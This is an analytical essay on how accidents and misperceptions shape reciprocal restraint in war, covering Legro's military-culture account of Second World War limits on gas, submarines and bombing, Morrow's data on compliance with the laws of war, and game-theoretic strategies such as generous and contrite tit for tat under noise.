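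British officers were just as unwilling to treat reports about gas as a provocation. Late in 1940, reports reached London that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia. The local commander proposed threatening retaliation in kind. The War Office refused, because a threat that Britain might not carry out could suggest to Germany that Britain was afraid of a gas war. If the Italians did use gas, there was to be no publicity. In 1942 the army preferred to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China.

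When Stalin feared a German gas attack in 1942, Churchill pledged that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. This alarmed the British chiefs of staff, who had no means of checking a Soviet claim. Britain might have had to begin chemical warfare in the west because of a false report from the eastern front.

The worst accident happened at Bari, in Italy, in December 1943. German bombers hit an American supply ship, the John Harvey, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs to deter a gas attack or retaliate against one. Gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town. About 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from the contaminated water and air. The Allies could have blamed Germany, and Germany could have taken the cargo as proof that the Allies meant to use gas. Instead, the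 Allies censored the news and told doctors to describe the injuries only in general terms. When they could no longer keep the secret, their commanders prepared a statement admitting the accident and repeating that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.

At Anzio, where the Allies landed in January 1944, a German shell struck a store of Allied chemical munitions and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident. The German commander believed him, although a lie would have put the Germans at a disadvantage. As with the Saxon's apology for the Prussian guns, the explanation arrived before the other side had responded. The story is weak evidence because it relies on one British official's recollection.

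Restraint held even as Germany collapsed. In April 1945 an accident at a chemical depot contaminated the surrounding twenty kilometres. The German military feared that the Allies would use such an incident as an excuse to use gas, so it proposed to stop moving its own gas and tell the Allies where it was stored. Hitler refused, but the Allies still did not use gas.

### Legro's explanation

Legro argues that whether an accident led to escalation depended on military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs and norms about the best way to fight. If a forbidden weapon fits those beliefs, officers emphasise the enemy's malice, encourage propaganda about the incident and point out the benefits of escalation. If it does not, they hold back inflammatory information, treat the incident as an accident whatever the evidence, and try to reassure the enemy.

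| Forbidden act | Dominant British view | Dominant German view | Who led the escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on civilian ships | A weapon for weaker powers, since battleships decide wars at sea | The main purpose of the U-boat force | Germany |
| Bombing of cities | The best way to win a war | Less important than helping the army advance | Britain |
| Poison gas | A technical nuisance that complicates the battlefield | An obstacle to fast-moving attacks | Neither |

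Legro argues that culture also affects which accidents happen. Dönitz trained his crews to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and on the eve of war they needed written instructions explaining how to follow the submarine rules. In the Royal Navy's first submarine accident, on 10 September 1939, HMS Triton torpedoed another British submarine, the Oxley. Legro finds the mistake unsurprising because British submariners had trained to attack warships, including other submarines. In December HMS Salmon sighted the German liner Bremen at 2,000 yards. The Salmon surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove the submarine off. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, so the Salmon could lawfully have torpedoed it without warning.

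Legro tests this account against three others. The first is Clausewitz's idea of friction, the confusion that makes accidents unavoidable in war. The second is the security dilemma, in which each side's fear of a surprise attack tempts it to strike first. The third is the traditional view that armed forces always press for escalation. Culture correctly predicts all seven outcomes in Legro's summary, and the traditional view predicts three. Friction and the security dilemma each get two right and make no prediction about the Oxley.

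The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because Legro already knew the outcomes when he assigned the predictions, and some of his choices are debatable. In the summary, for example, friction predicts no accident in the case of the Athenia, although the article says that the fog of war probably contributed. The submarine comparison is also very small. Eighteen U-boats were in position around the British Isles when the war began. Their crews shared a culture, but only Lemp's boat sank a passenger liner that evening. Culture may have made such an error more likely, but a single sinking can't show by how much.

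Legro has a good reply to the objection that the beliefs in the table merely reflect each country's interests. Britain lived on seaborne trade, so its navy had an obvious reason to dislike submarine attacks on merchant ships. But until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected to fight Japan, another island dependent on shipping, and could not afford enough battleships to do so. It still never seriously considered using cheaper submarines for a blockade. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 1996) treats decisions about using force in war as an especially hard test for the theory, because most scholars would expect outside pressures to outweigh a service's habits in those decisions.

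### Fear of retaliation and the crisis of 1940

Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint over gas without reference to culture. Halder worried about starting a gas war, and the British army ignored Japan's use of gas partly because India was vulnerable to gas attack. Legro accepts that this was a strategic calculation, but points out that the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk, which suggests that they also disliked gas for other reasons. By then the RAF also preferred to load its bombers with explosives and incendiaries rather than gas. Because fear of retaliation and dislike of gas both favoured restraint, it is hard to separate their effects in this case.

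Bombing is a better example because the limit failed despite the fear of reprisal. France's defence ministry told Hoch's institute that French bombers had stayed away from German territory until the night of 10–11 May 1940 to avoid giving the stronger Luftwaffe a pretext for reprisals. On 7 May Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was superior in the air. Eight days later the RAF had permission to bomb. In that time Germany had invaded France and the Low Countries, but the RAF's culture had not changed and the balance of air power had not shifted in Britain's favour.

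In a passage that Arnold quotes, the historian Richard Overy attributes the British decision to the critical situation in the Battle of France, not to the German air raids. According to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Bombing War*, he also rejects the German bombing of Rotterdam as the cause. If Overy is right, no accident was needed to end the limit on bombing German towns. His explanation also weakens Legro's claim that the stakes can't explain the different outcomes because all the cases belong to the same war. The stakes for Britain were much higher in May 1940 than in September 1939.

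Desperation explains why Britain wanted to act, and Legro's account still helps explain why it chose bombing. *The Royal Air Force in the Battle of France* describes the RAF arguing throughout the battle that its home-based bombers should attack oil and industry in Germany instead of supporting the armies. The RAF had spent two decades developing the belief that bombing could break an enemy's economy and morale. When the cabinet looked for a way to hit back, bombing Germany was the offensive its air force was most ready to provide.

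It is less certain that the RAF also converted Churchill. Legro portrays him as a sceptic about bombing who changed his mind in 1940, influenced by air force advice. By 8 July he saw no other way to defeat Hitler than an "absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. But the International Churchill Society (2013) quotes him telling the War Cabinet in March 1918 that being able to drop five hundred tons of bombs a night on enemy cities and factories would be decisive. He may have believed that enough bombs would win a war, while doubting that terror alone would. In that case the RAF had less persuading to do than Legro supposes.

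Strategic interest can also explain Germany's restraint. In May 1940 the Luftwaffe was busy helping to defeat France, and Hitler still hoped for peace with Britain, so revenge for Mönchengladbach would have served no purpose. Legro replies that even after July, when it was clear that Britain would fight on, the Luftwaffe's main task was still to defeat the RAF and support an invasion. Hitler reserved terror bombing for retaliation.

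Some historians suggest that Churchill's motive for the reply against Berlin was to relieve the RAF's hard-pressed fighters by provoking Germany into attacking London instead of their airfields. Legro finds little direct evidence for this, and the fighter force was not yet in serious trouble on 24 August. The theory may appeal because the German attacks did shift to London afterwards.

Legro advises having civilian experts review military plans in peacetime, before a service's habits have narrowed the choices available in a crisis. This might have helped with the U-boat crews, whose training contradicted Hitler's orders. It would probably have done less to preserve the limit on bombing. According to Times Higher Education, Churchill and Clement Attlee, the leader of the Labour Party, both strongly favoured attacking targets in Germany even where this would endanger civilians.

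## Do agreed rules make restraint between enemies last longer?

Britain and Germany had treaties on submarines and gas but none on the bombing of cities, and the limit on submarines failed first. Three limits in one war are too few to show whether a treaty helps. The political scientist James Morrow compared treaties with conduct across twentieth-century wars. His draft book chapters appear in the *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a seminar series that New York University's Institute for International Law and Justice (IILJ) has posted online. He concludes that agreed rules strengthen restraint, chiefly when both sides have ratified them, because each side then knows what to expect from the other.

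### What a treaty settles in advance

In the repeated game between the two shops, restraint and constant attack could both be stable. Morrow argues that enemies at war face a similar range of outcomes, and that a treaty gives them a shared expectation of which one they will get. Game theorists call this expectation a common conjecture. For the treaty to hold, each side must also do best by keeping its rules as long as the other does.

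Morrow uses ice hockey as one example. North American professionals have an unwritten code for fights: two players agree to fight and stop when one drops to the ice. Some Russian players broke the code when they first joined the league. International hockey has no such code, and fights there are rare. In 1987, a brawl between the Canadian and Soviet junior teams drew in every player, and the officials had to turn off the arena lights to end it.

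A treaty can settle what counts as a violation. The Hague rules of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so when Germany released gas from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, it claimed to have broken no rule. Britain and France then used cylinders too, and in February 1916 France was the first to fire gas shells.

A treaty can also settle when a reply to a violation is justified. In Morrow's account, a side that uses a forbidden method frees its enemy to do the same. A reply that is too strong may look like a new violation and start a spiral of retaliation, but without any reply the enemy has little reason to control its troops.

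The hardest acts to judge are those of soldiers acting without state orders. The laws of war bind soldiers as well as states, and they make each state responsible for training and disciplining its troops. A state therefore has to answer for acts it never ordered, as an operator might for an AI agent. Morrow thinks the victim should respond to a violation that is enemy policy by changing its own policy, and to violations by individual soldiers by pressing the enemy to discipline them. If individual violations are widespread, though, the victim may be unable to tell whether they are enemy policy.

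### How expectations decide what soldiers do

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow, 2009), the mathematical companion to these chapters, uses a model to show how much depends on expectations. Soldiers from two armies meet in random pairs, and each keeps or breaks a rule. Each gets 0 if both keep it and −1 if both break it. A soldier who breaks it alone gets T, the temptation, minus his personal reluctance, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the army. His victim gets V, which can be worse than −1, for example when a soldier exposes himself to accept a fake surrender.

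Suppose T is 0.1 and V is −1.2. If a share *b* of the enemy breaks the rule, a soldier with reluctance *t* gets −1.2*b* by keeping it and −*b* + (1 − *b*)(0.1 − *t*) by breaking it. When the same share of both armies breaks the rule, the soldier who is just undecided has a reluctance of *b*. Putting *b* in place of *t* and setting the two payoffs equal gives

*b*² − 0.9*b* + 0.1 = 0, so *b* is about 0.13 or 0.77.

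At 13%, the violators are the tenth of the army who would gain from breaking the rule against a law-abiding enemy, plus a few who break it to protect themselves. The other solution, 77%, is a tipping point. If soldiers expect more violations than that, more of them break the rule out of fear until everyone does, and that outcome is also stable. If V worsens to −1.5, the equation has no solution and universal violation is the only outcome left.

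These soldiers never expect to meet the same opponent again, so fear of retaliation does not restrain them. The infantry in the trenches could learn from experience what to expect from the battalion opposite. Soldiers who meet strangers have to learn what to expect in some other way, and they can learn it from a public treaty backed by training.

### What happened in the wars

Morrow and his assistant Hyeran Jo covered the wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion (begun in 1899) to the 1991 Gulf War. They split each war into pairs of enemies and rated each side's compliance in nine areas, such as prisoners of war and conduct at sea, by how serious and how frequent its violations were. The figures here leave out one area, declarations of war, because reciprocity is impossible there. In the 947 cases that the coders judged from evidence, 41% showed full compliance, 32% high compliance,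 21% low compliance and 6% noncompliance.

The two sides tended to comply to a similar degree. With each pair counted once from each side, their compliance was at the same level in 580 of 1,066 cases and no more than one level apart in 93%, though matching the same scores at random would put about 78% within one level. The pattern is clearer at the extremes. When one side complied fully, the other did too in 69% of cases, but when one side was noncompliant, the other complied fully in only 2 of 60.

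Some wars may have been milder for both sides, so Morrow controls for the intensity of the war, the balance of power and other factors. The link between the two sides' conduct remains, and it is stronger when both had ratified the most recent treaty in the area (joint ratification). Responses in kind are 28 to 162% stronger under joint ratification than in other cases by one method, and roughly twice as strong by another. Joint ratification therefore also makes violations more likely to bring violations in return.

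At first, the simple averages show no benefit from agreed rules. Each score below is the sum of both sides' compliance levels, from 2 (both complied fully) to 8 (neither complied at all).

| Areas | Neither side ratified | Both sides ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Little room for individual violations | 3.21 (119 pairs) | 2.84 (104 pairs) |
| Much room for individual violations | 5.09 (47 pairs) | 4.40 (157 pairs) |
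| All areas | 3.74 (166 pairs) | 3.78 (261 pairs) |

Joint ratification comes with better conduct in each group but not in the total, because most of the pairs that had both ratified are in areas where rules are harder to keep. But the first row is misleading because no state ever ratified a treaty on aerial bombing, so all 80 bombing pairs are among the 119 that had not both ratified. Without them, the average for the remaining 39 is also about 2.84. The visible benefit therefore comes entirely from the second row, which covers prisoners, the wounded, civilians and cultural property.

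Pairs in which only one side had ratified did worst, averaging 4.23. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) reports that democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, while ratification does not affect other states' compliance. The later estimates use an index on which higher scores mean more violations and a nondemocracy that has not ratified scores 0. A democracy scores 0.67 without ratifying and −0.50 if it alone has ratified. A nondemocracy that alone has ratified scores −0.01. Nondemocracies show more restraint only when their enemy has ratified too. Bombing accounts for about a third of the extra violations by democracies that had not ratified.

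The evidence is mixed for Morrow's expectation that clear legal definitions strengthen reciprocity. Clarity made responses stronger only where at least one side had not ratified the treaty. Where both sides had ratified it, only ten cases involved legally disputed violations, too few for a useful comparison.

There is better evidence that the rules keep retaliation in the same area as the original violation. If enemies often answered the abuse of prisoners by attacking civilians, for instance, unusually bad treatment of prisoners by one side would tend to go with unusually bad treatment of civilians by the other. Morrow tests 28 such links between different areas and finds five that are statistically significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about three. Two of the five are in the opposite direction from what wider retaliation would produce. Individual cases of wider retaliation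 may still have happened.

### Why the ban on gas held better than the protection of civilians

The area made as much difference to compliance as anything else Morrow measured. Here are the average scores on the same scale, along with who could usually break each rule.

| Area | Combined score | Who could break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2.49 | Commanders who issue the weapons |
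| Ceasefires | 3.29 | Local commanders |
| Aerial bombing | 3.39 | Pilots |
| Conduct at sea | 3.56 | Ship captains |
| Cultural property | 4.18 | Individual soldiers |
| The wounded | 4.24 | Individual soldiers |
| Prisoners of war | 4.64 | Individual soldiers |
| Civilians | 5.09 | Individual soldiers |

Once Morrow controls for other factors, conduct at sea moves ahead of bombing and the rest of the ranking stays the same. A soldier can't use gas unless his commanders supply it, so a gas attack is good evidence that they ordered it. But any soldier can shoot a man who is trying to surrender, and the enemy may never learn whether anyone told him to. Lemp's torpedoing of the Athenia, against Hitler's orders, falls between these two cases. The ranking gives another reason why gas was not used in the Second World War, besides fear of retaliation and the armed forces' dislike of it.

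The coders' assumptions could have exaggerated the differences. The coders recorded full compliance when specialist studies did not mention gas, but assumed occasional major violations when they found nothing on civilians, prisoners or the wounded. Morrow gets the same ranking after dropping the assumed scores for those three areas, though the assumption about gas remains. The differences may also arise because soldiers can profit from looting civilians, who usually can't hit back.

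Morrow attributes 57 of the 61 cases of noncompliance, the worst category of conduct, to a definite or probable decision by the state rather than to individuals. Enemies responded at least as strongly to individual violations as to state policy. He suggests that retaliation rarely changes the mind of a government that has already chosen to break the rules, but may persuade a government to discipline its soldiers.

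### When the first violation came

In the average case, a side had about a 15% chance of breaking a given rule within the first month of war, more than 30% within six months, and more than 50% within two years if the war lasted that long. The daily risk was highest at the start. Once one side had broken a rule, the other had almost a five-in-six chance of doing so within five days. Conditions that lowered overall compliance also tended to bring the first violation sooner.

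These dates do not distinguish accidents from decisions. Morrow dates Germany's first violation at sea against the Western Allies to 3 September 1939, the day Lemp torpedoed the Athenia, and lists it among early violations that favoured the side committing them. Unrestricted submarine warfare did favour Germany, but Lemp had acted against orders. Some of the quick responses in the data may also have followed accidents.

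### Do states ratify only what they would do anyway?

Governments that already intend to spare prisoners can easily ratify a treaty on prisoners. If no others did, ratification would correlate with good conduct even if the treaty changed nothing. Morrow partly accepts this objection, since he thinks ratification usefully screens out states that don't intend to comply. Japan never ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. In 1942 it announced that it would apply the convention with the necessary changes, but it fell far short of doing so.

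In *Gaming the Laws of War*, the legal scholar Adam Chilton reviews Morrow's finished book, *Order within anarchy* (2014), which keeps the draft's main findings. Chilton reads Morrow as arguing that treaties matter because they reveal what states want, without changing it. Revealing this can still affect conduct, because a state that expects its captured soldiers to be safe has more reason to spare the prisoners it takes. If states that ratified behaved better only because they were already inclined to, their conduct would not depend on whether their enemy had ratified. Among nondemocracies it did, although enemies that ratify the same treaties may also be alike in other ways.

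Germany's prison camps offer a comparison within a single state. Chilton reports that about 4% of Western prisoners died in them, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners, or more than three million men. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the relevant treaties, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also saw the war in the east as one of annihilation against people they considered racially inferior, so Soviet ratification probably would not have saved most of those men.

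Historical data can't easily settle whether public opinion creates pressure to comply with the laws of war, so Chilton tested this with a survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*. He found qualified support for the view that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. Pressure may also come from outside the war. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of wars from 1900 to 2003, finds that states that had ratified the bans on targeting civilians were more likely to obey them if they had strong democratic allies and trading partners.

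Chilton adds that ratification stops being a useful signal of intent to comply once every country has ratified, and 196 countries have joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. On Morrow's theory, pressing reluctant states to ratify is a mistake because it hides which ones mean to comply. Chilton suggests that negotiating new treaties, for example on cyberattacks, might reveal more about states' intentions.

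### Should the rules depend on reciprocity at all?

Many of the laws of war bind each side even if the other breaks them. The Geneva Conventions bind states "in all circumstances" and forbid reprisals against prisoners and civilians. The political scientist Bryan Peeler gives the history in *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), an essay for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point. The founders of the Red Cross feared that protection would lose its moral purpose if it depended on how the enemy behaved. Later reformers feared that reciprocity would let each side excuse cruelty by claiming that the other had started it.

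Peeler argues that reciprocity persists in practice. The United States and Britain, for example, objected to giving prisoner-of-war status to irregular fighters who offered no guarantees in return. In the Lieber Institute's *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (2026), he distinguishes direct exchange, such as the prisoner swaps between Russia and Ukraine, from two broader kinds of reciprocity. In diffuse reciprocity, a state behaves well to uphold shared norms and its reputation over the long term. In strategic reciprocity, it behaves well because restraint brings advantages such as legitimacy and allies. Peeler wants the law to build on mutual recognition between enemies and abandon retaliation.

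The broader kinds of reciprocity go well beyond the usual meaning of the word. A state that treats prisoners well to impress its allies is not responding to anything the enemy did. Its restraint is safer when blame is uncertain, because a false report about the enemy gives it no reason to stop. The ban on reprisals also covers prisoners and civilians, the two areas with the worst record in Morrow's ranking. In both, it is especially hard to know whether the enemy ordered an act.

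States may not obey such a ban under pressure. Morrow finds only seven cases in which a side kept the rules, apparently by choice, while its enemy committed frequent major violations. Five of the seven concern the enemy's wounded, and four of those five come from wars after 1949. The conventions may have contributed to this, but four cases are too few to tell.

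## How much error can reciprocity survive?

Plain tit for tat survives very little error. When both sides follow it, one accidental attack can start an endless feud. If every move has a 1% chance of going wrong, they hold back only half the time. With a suitable amount of forgiveness, that rises to about 97%.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) illustrates such noise with a South Korean airliner that flew over the Soviet Union by mistake in September 1983. The Soviets shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard, and Cold War tensions rose sharply but briefly.

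### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose Alder and Birch both play tit for tat. On the third weekend Alder means to hold back, but a faulty program floods Birch's site with orders.

| Weekend | Alder | Birch | Payoffs (Alder, Birch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Holds back | Holds back | 3, 3 |
| 3 | Attacks by accident | Holds back | 5, 0 |
| 4 | Holds back | Attacks | 0, 5 |
| 5 | Attacks | Holds back | 5, 0 |
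| 6 | Holds back | Attacks | 0, 5 |

On weekend 4 Birch copies Alder's attack while Alder copies Birch's restraint. The next weekend they swap roles, and they keep alternating. Each shop now averages 2.5 a weekend, down from 3, although both are following their rule exactly. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, describes the same pattern.

Only another error can end the feud, but an error can also make it worse. If the shop due to attack holds back by mistake, both shops then hold back and the feud ends. If the shop due to hold back attacks by mistake, both attack every weekend until another error occurs.

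If each shop has a 1% error rate, the chance that neither errs on a given weekend is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%. That leaves a 1.99% chance of at least one error, so peace lasts about 50 weekends on average (1/0.0199).

To find the long-run rate of restraint, let *c* be the chance that a shop holds back on a given weekend. The other shop copies it the next weekend, with a 1% chance of doing the opposite, so it holds back with probability 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*). In the long run this must equal *c* itself:

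*c* = 0.01 + 0.98*c*, so *c* = 1/2.

A lower error rate would only delay the same result. At 1%, the chance of restraint falls to 68% by weekend 50 and 57% by weekend 100. Eventually all four combinations of moves are equally common, and each shop averages 2.25, the same as if both tossed coins. Wu and Axelrod credit this result to Per Molander, who proved in 1985 that it holds for any amount of noise.

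Reciprocity is similarly vulnerable to error in evolving populations. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) examines fixed rules that, like tit for tat, respond only to the other side's last move. Among these rules, any error removes the advantage that repeated meetings give to cooperation.

### How much forgiveness is safe?

Generous tit for tat returns restraint for restraint but forgives each attack with probability *q*. After an accident, each retaliation happens with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of retaliations is (1 − *q*)/*q*. That is nine if the shops forgive one attack in ten, and two if they forgive one in three.

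The calculation of long-run restraint needs one change. A shop now intends to hold back if the other held back, and also in a share *q* of the cases where the other attacked. With *q* at 1/3 and errors at 1%,

*c* = 0.01 + 0.98 × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/3), so *c* is about 0.97.

Forgiving everything would raise this only to 99%, and would leave the shop defenceless. To see where the limit lies, suppose Birch is generous and Alder considers attacking once. Leave errors aside and assume that another meeting is almost certain. Alder gains 2 now. Next weekend Birch retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, which costs Alder 3. The attack doesn't pay as long as

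3 × (1 − *q*) ≥ 2, which means *q* ≤ 1/3.

Alder could also attack every weekend. It would then get 5 whenever Birch forgave and 1 whenever Birch didn't, an average of 1 + 4*q*. This beats steady restraint only if *q* is above 1/2, so the limit from a single attack is stricter. The highest safe forgiveness rate is therefore 1/3, or slightly less once errors are counted.

| Birch's forgiveness rate | Restraint between two such players, 1% error | Alder's average if it attacks every other weekend | Alder's average if it always attacks |
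|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 1/10 | 92% | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 3.25 | 3.00 |

Alder gets 3 by always holding back. Most of the benefit of forgiveness comes from the first small amount. Raising forgiveness above 1/3 adds about one percentage point of restraint and makes attacking every other weekend profitable.

The safe limit on forgiveness also depends on the continuation probability *w*, because Alder suffers the retaliation only if the shops meet again. The limit becomes 1 − 2/(3*w*), so less forgiveness is safe when the shops are less likely to meet again. The limit is 1/6 when *w* is 0.8 and zero when *w* is 2/3, the lowest *w* at which tit for tat can restrain Alder at all.

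Forgiving at random also prevents a rival from predicting which attacks will be forgiven. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) compares generous tit for tat with tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. If Birch followed tit for two tats, Alder could attack every other weekend without provoking retaliation, and average 4.

In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod recalls seeing a trusting player lose this way at a US-Soviet conference in 1988. He had two security specialists, Catherine Kelleher and Sergei Blagovolin, play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which every choice had a one-in-six chance of coming out wrong. Kelleher defected in six of the nine rounds, only once by accident. Blagovolin attributed most of her defections to error because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. Kelleher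 had expected him to think so, and she won by 25 points to 15.

In simulations of evolution, generous rules win only under some conditions. According to *Evolution of Communication in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let 121 rules compete with 1% error. Tit for tat took over early, then lost to a version that forgave 10% of defections, which in turn lost to a more generous one. But in *Reactive Strategies*, Júnior, da Silva and Wardil (2014) show that generous tit for tat wins only if the number of competing rules is not too large, and that defection wins otherwise.

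### Contrition, and changing course after a bad result

A shop that knows it attacked by accident can also end the feud by accepting the punishment. Under this strategy, called contrite tit for tat, the shop holds back after its accidental attack and does not treat the other side's retaliation as a new offence. If the other side attacks unprovoked, the shop retaliates until the other side holds back.

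Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, looks at its own results. It repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Here is the same accident on weekend 3 when both shops are contrite, and when both use win-stay, lose-shift:

| Weekend | Alder, contrite | Birch, contrite | Alder, win-stay, lose-shift | Birch, win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attacks by accident | Holds back | Attacks by accident | Holds back |
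| 4 | Holds back | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| 5 | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

Both rules restore cooperation by weekend 5, but they divide the loss differently. Without the accident, each shop would have earned 6 over weekends 3 and 4. Two contrite shops get 5 each, because the retaliation compensates the victim. Under win-stay, lose-shift, Alder still gets 6 and Birch gets only 1.

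In Axelrod's conference game, contrition would have helped both players. He calculates that if they had played contrite tit for tat and suffered the same accidents, Kelleher would have scored 27 and Blagovolin 22.

Contrition requires a player to know about its own mistake. In September 1939 Germany's leaders believed that no U-boat had sunk the Athenia, so at first they saw nothing to be contrite about. The rule also fails when the supposed attack never happened. Suppose nobody attacks on weekend 3, but Birch's site crashes and Birch blames Alder. Birch retaliates on weekend 4. Alder knows it did nothing, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates on weekend 5. Birch thought the matter was settled, because it had taken its revenge and Alder had held back in the meantime, so it treats Alder's retaliation as a new offence. Each is certain that the other started it, and they return to the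 alternating feud of plain tit for tat.

Real conflicts often have this form. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) quotes Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army: "Everyone claims to be reacting appropriately to someone else's violence."

Generosity still works here, because a forgiving shop can leave an attack unanswered without knowing who started the feud. Two shops using win-stay, lose-shift also recover, after two bad weekends.

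| Rule | After its own accidental attack | After the other side's accidental attack | After an attack that only one side believes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Feud with another tit-for-tat player | Feud with another tit-for-tat player | Feud with another tit-for-tat player |
| Generous tit for tat | Peace after a few retaliations | Peace after a few retaliations | Peace after a few retaliations |
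| Contrite tit for tat | Peace after one retaliation | Peace if the other side is contrite too | Feud, even if both are contrite |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Peace if both sides use it | Peace if both sides use it | Peace if both sides use it |

The weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it repeatedly gives in to a rival that attacks every weekend. Both moves bring it a bad result, so it alternates between holding back and attacking. The rival's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as peace. Because the 5 comes first, constant attack with these payoffs gives the rival more than peace would at any continuation probability below 1. In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah called the rule Simpleton because of its many shortcomings.

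### Which rules did best in a noisy tournament?

Nowak and Sigmund revived the rule in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), where it did unexpectedly well in simulated evolution. Axelrod admits the paper made him feel "a little protective" of tit for tat, so he and Jianzhong Wu tested the rule against the 63 programs from his second tournament, with a 1% chance that any move would be flipped. Games averaged 151 moves, so a typical game contained about three errors.

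Generous tit for tat, which forgave 10% of defections, scored higher than all 63 programs. Contrite tit for tat scored higher than all but five of them. Win-stay, lose-shift ranked below 55 of the programs, and a generous version of it ranked below 48. Wu and Axelrod repeated the test with error rates from 0.1% to 10%. Generous and contrite tit for tat did well at all of these rates, and contrite tit for tat did slightly better than generous once the rate exceeded 1%.

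Wu and Axelrod then let successful rules multiply at the expense of the others. After 2,000 generations, contrite tit for tat made up 97% of the population. Generous tit for tat had some early success but then declined, and both versions of win-stay, lose-shift had fallen below one in a million by the hundredth generation. Wu and Axelrod explain that generosity can repair anyone's error, which is valuable among programs whose designers never planned for noise. As those programs die out, the remaining players mostly repair their own errors, so contrition is enough.

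The tournament suited contrition because every error was an accidental move that both sides saw correctly and the player at fault knew to be an accident. No program had to deal with an attack that only one side believed had happened. The fixed forgiveness rate of 10% may also have put generosity at a disadvantage. At 1% error, two players with that rate hold back 92% of the time, compared with about 98% for two contrite players. At a forgiveness rate of 1/3, the gap nearly disappears.

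### What people do when moves go wrong

People playing for money also forgive more when they know that errors happen. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing. In most sessions every move had a 1/8 chance of being switched to its opposite, so about one round in four contained an error. Players learned of their own errors but could not tell whether the other player's move was intended.

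Cooperating meant giving up 2 points so that the other player received a larger number, which differed between sessions. These are the rates of cooperation in the last four games of each session:

| Points the other player received | Error rate | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% |
| 5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% |
| 8 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% |
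| 8 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% |
| 8 | None | 83% | 78% |

Cooperation was lowest when cooperating gave the other player 3 points. In that case, constant defection was the only stable outcome for selfish players. When cooperating gave the largest benefit, an error rate of one in sixteen did not visibly reduce cooperation, but a rate of one in eight reduced it by more than 20 percentage points.

In those sessions with the largest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues found that players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time when there were no errors, 77% at an error rate of 1/16 and 66% at 1/8. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. Under the most common cooperative strategies, players punished only after two or three defections. Nobody seemed to use win-stay, lose-shift, even in the sessions where two players using it would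 have had no reason to change strategy.

Patient play also scored well. With the largest benefit and the higher error rate, tit for two tats earned an expected 29.7 points per game against the mix of rules people used. Constant defection earned 21.0, yet it best described 23% of the players. Plain tit for tat earned 29.0, much better than the long-run calculation would suggest, probably because a game of about eight rounds is too short for a feud to do much harm. The patient players were also lucky in their opponents, since nobody seems to have tried defecting in the first round and then playing tit for two tats, which would have earned slightly more than the patient players did.

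FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repetition of the experiment, which succeeded.

### When neither side can see the other's moves

In the tournament and the experiment, both players saw which moves were actually made. Rivals often see only the effects of each other's moves. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter published a model of firms that have secretly agreed to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others do, and the price may drop because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. The firms cooperate until the price falls below a certain level, then compete for a fixed period, and then cooperate again.

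The same scheme can work for the two shops. Suppose they share a hosting company that publishes a list of outages. An attack always causes an outage, and ordinary faults cause one on 10% of weekends when nobody attacks. The continuation probability is 0.9. After any outage, both shops attack for a set number of weekends and then return to restraint.

An attack still gains Alder 2, but it raises the chance of punishment from 10% to 100%. Alder loses 2 for each weekend of punishment. If punishment lasts one weekend, the attack adds an expected loss of at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62, which is too little to deter Alder. If it lasts two weekends, the added loss is about 2.6, even after allowing for the false alarms that would have interrupted the peace anyway, so Alder does not attack.

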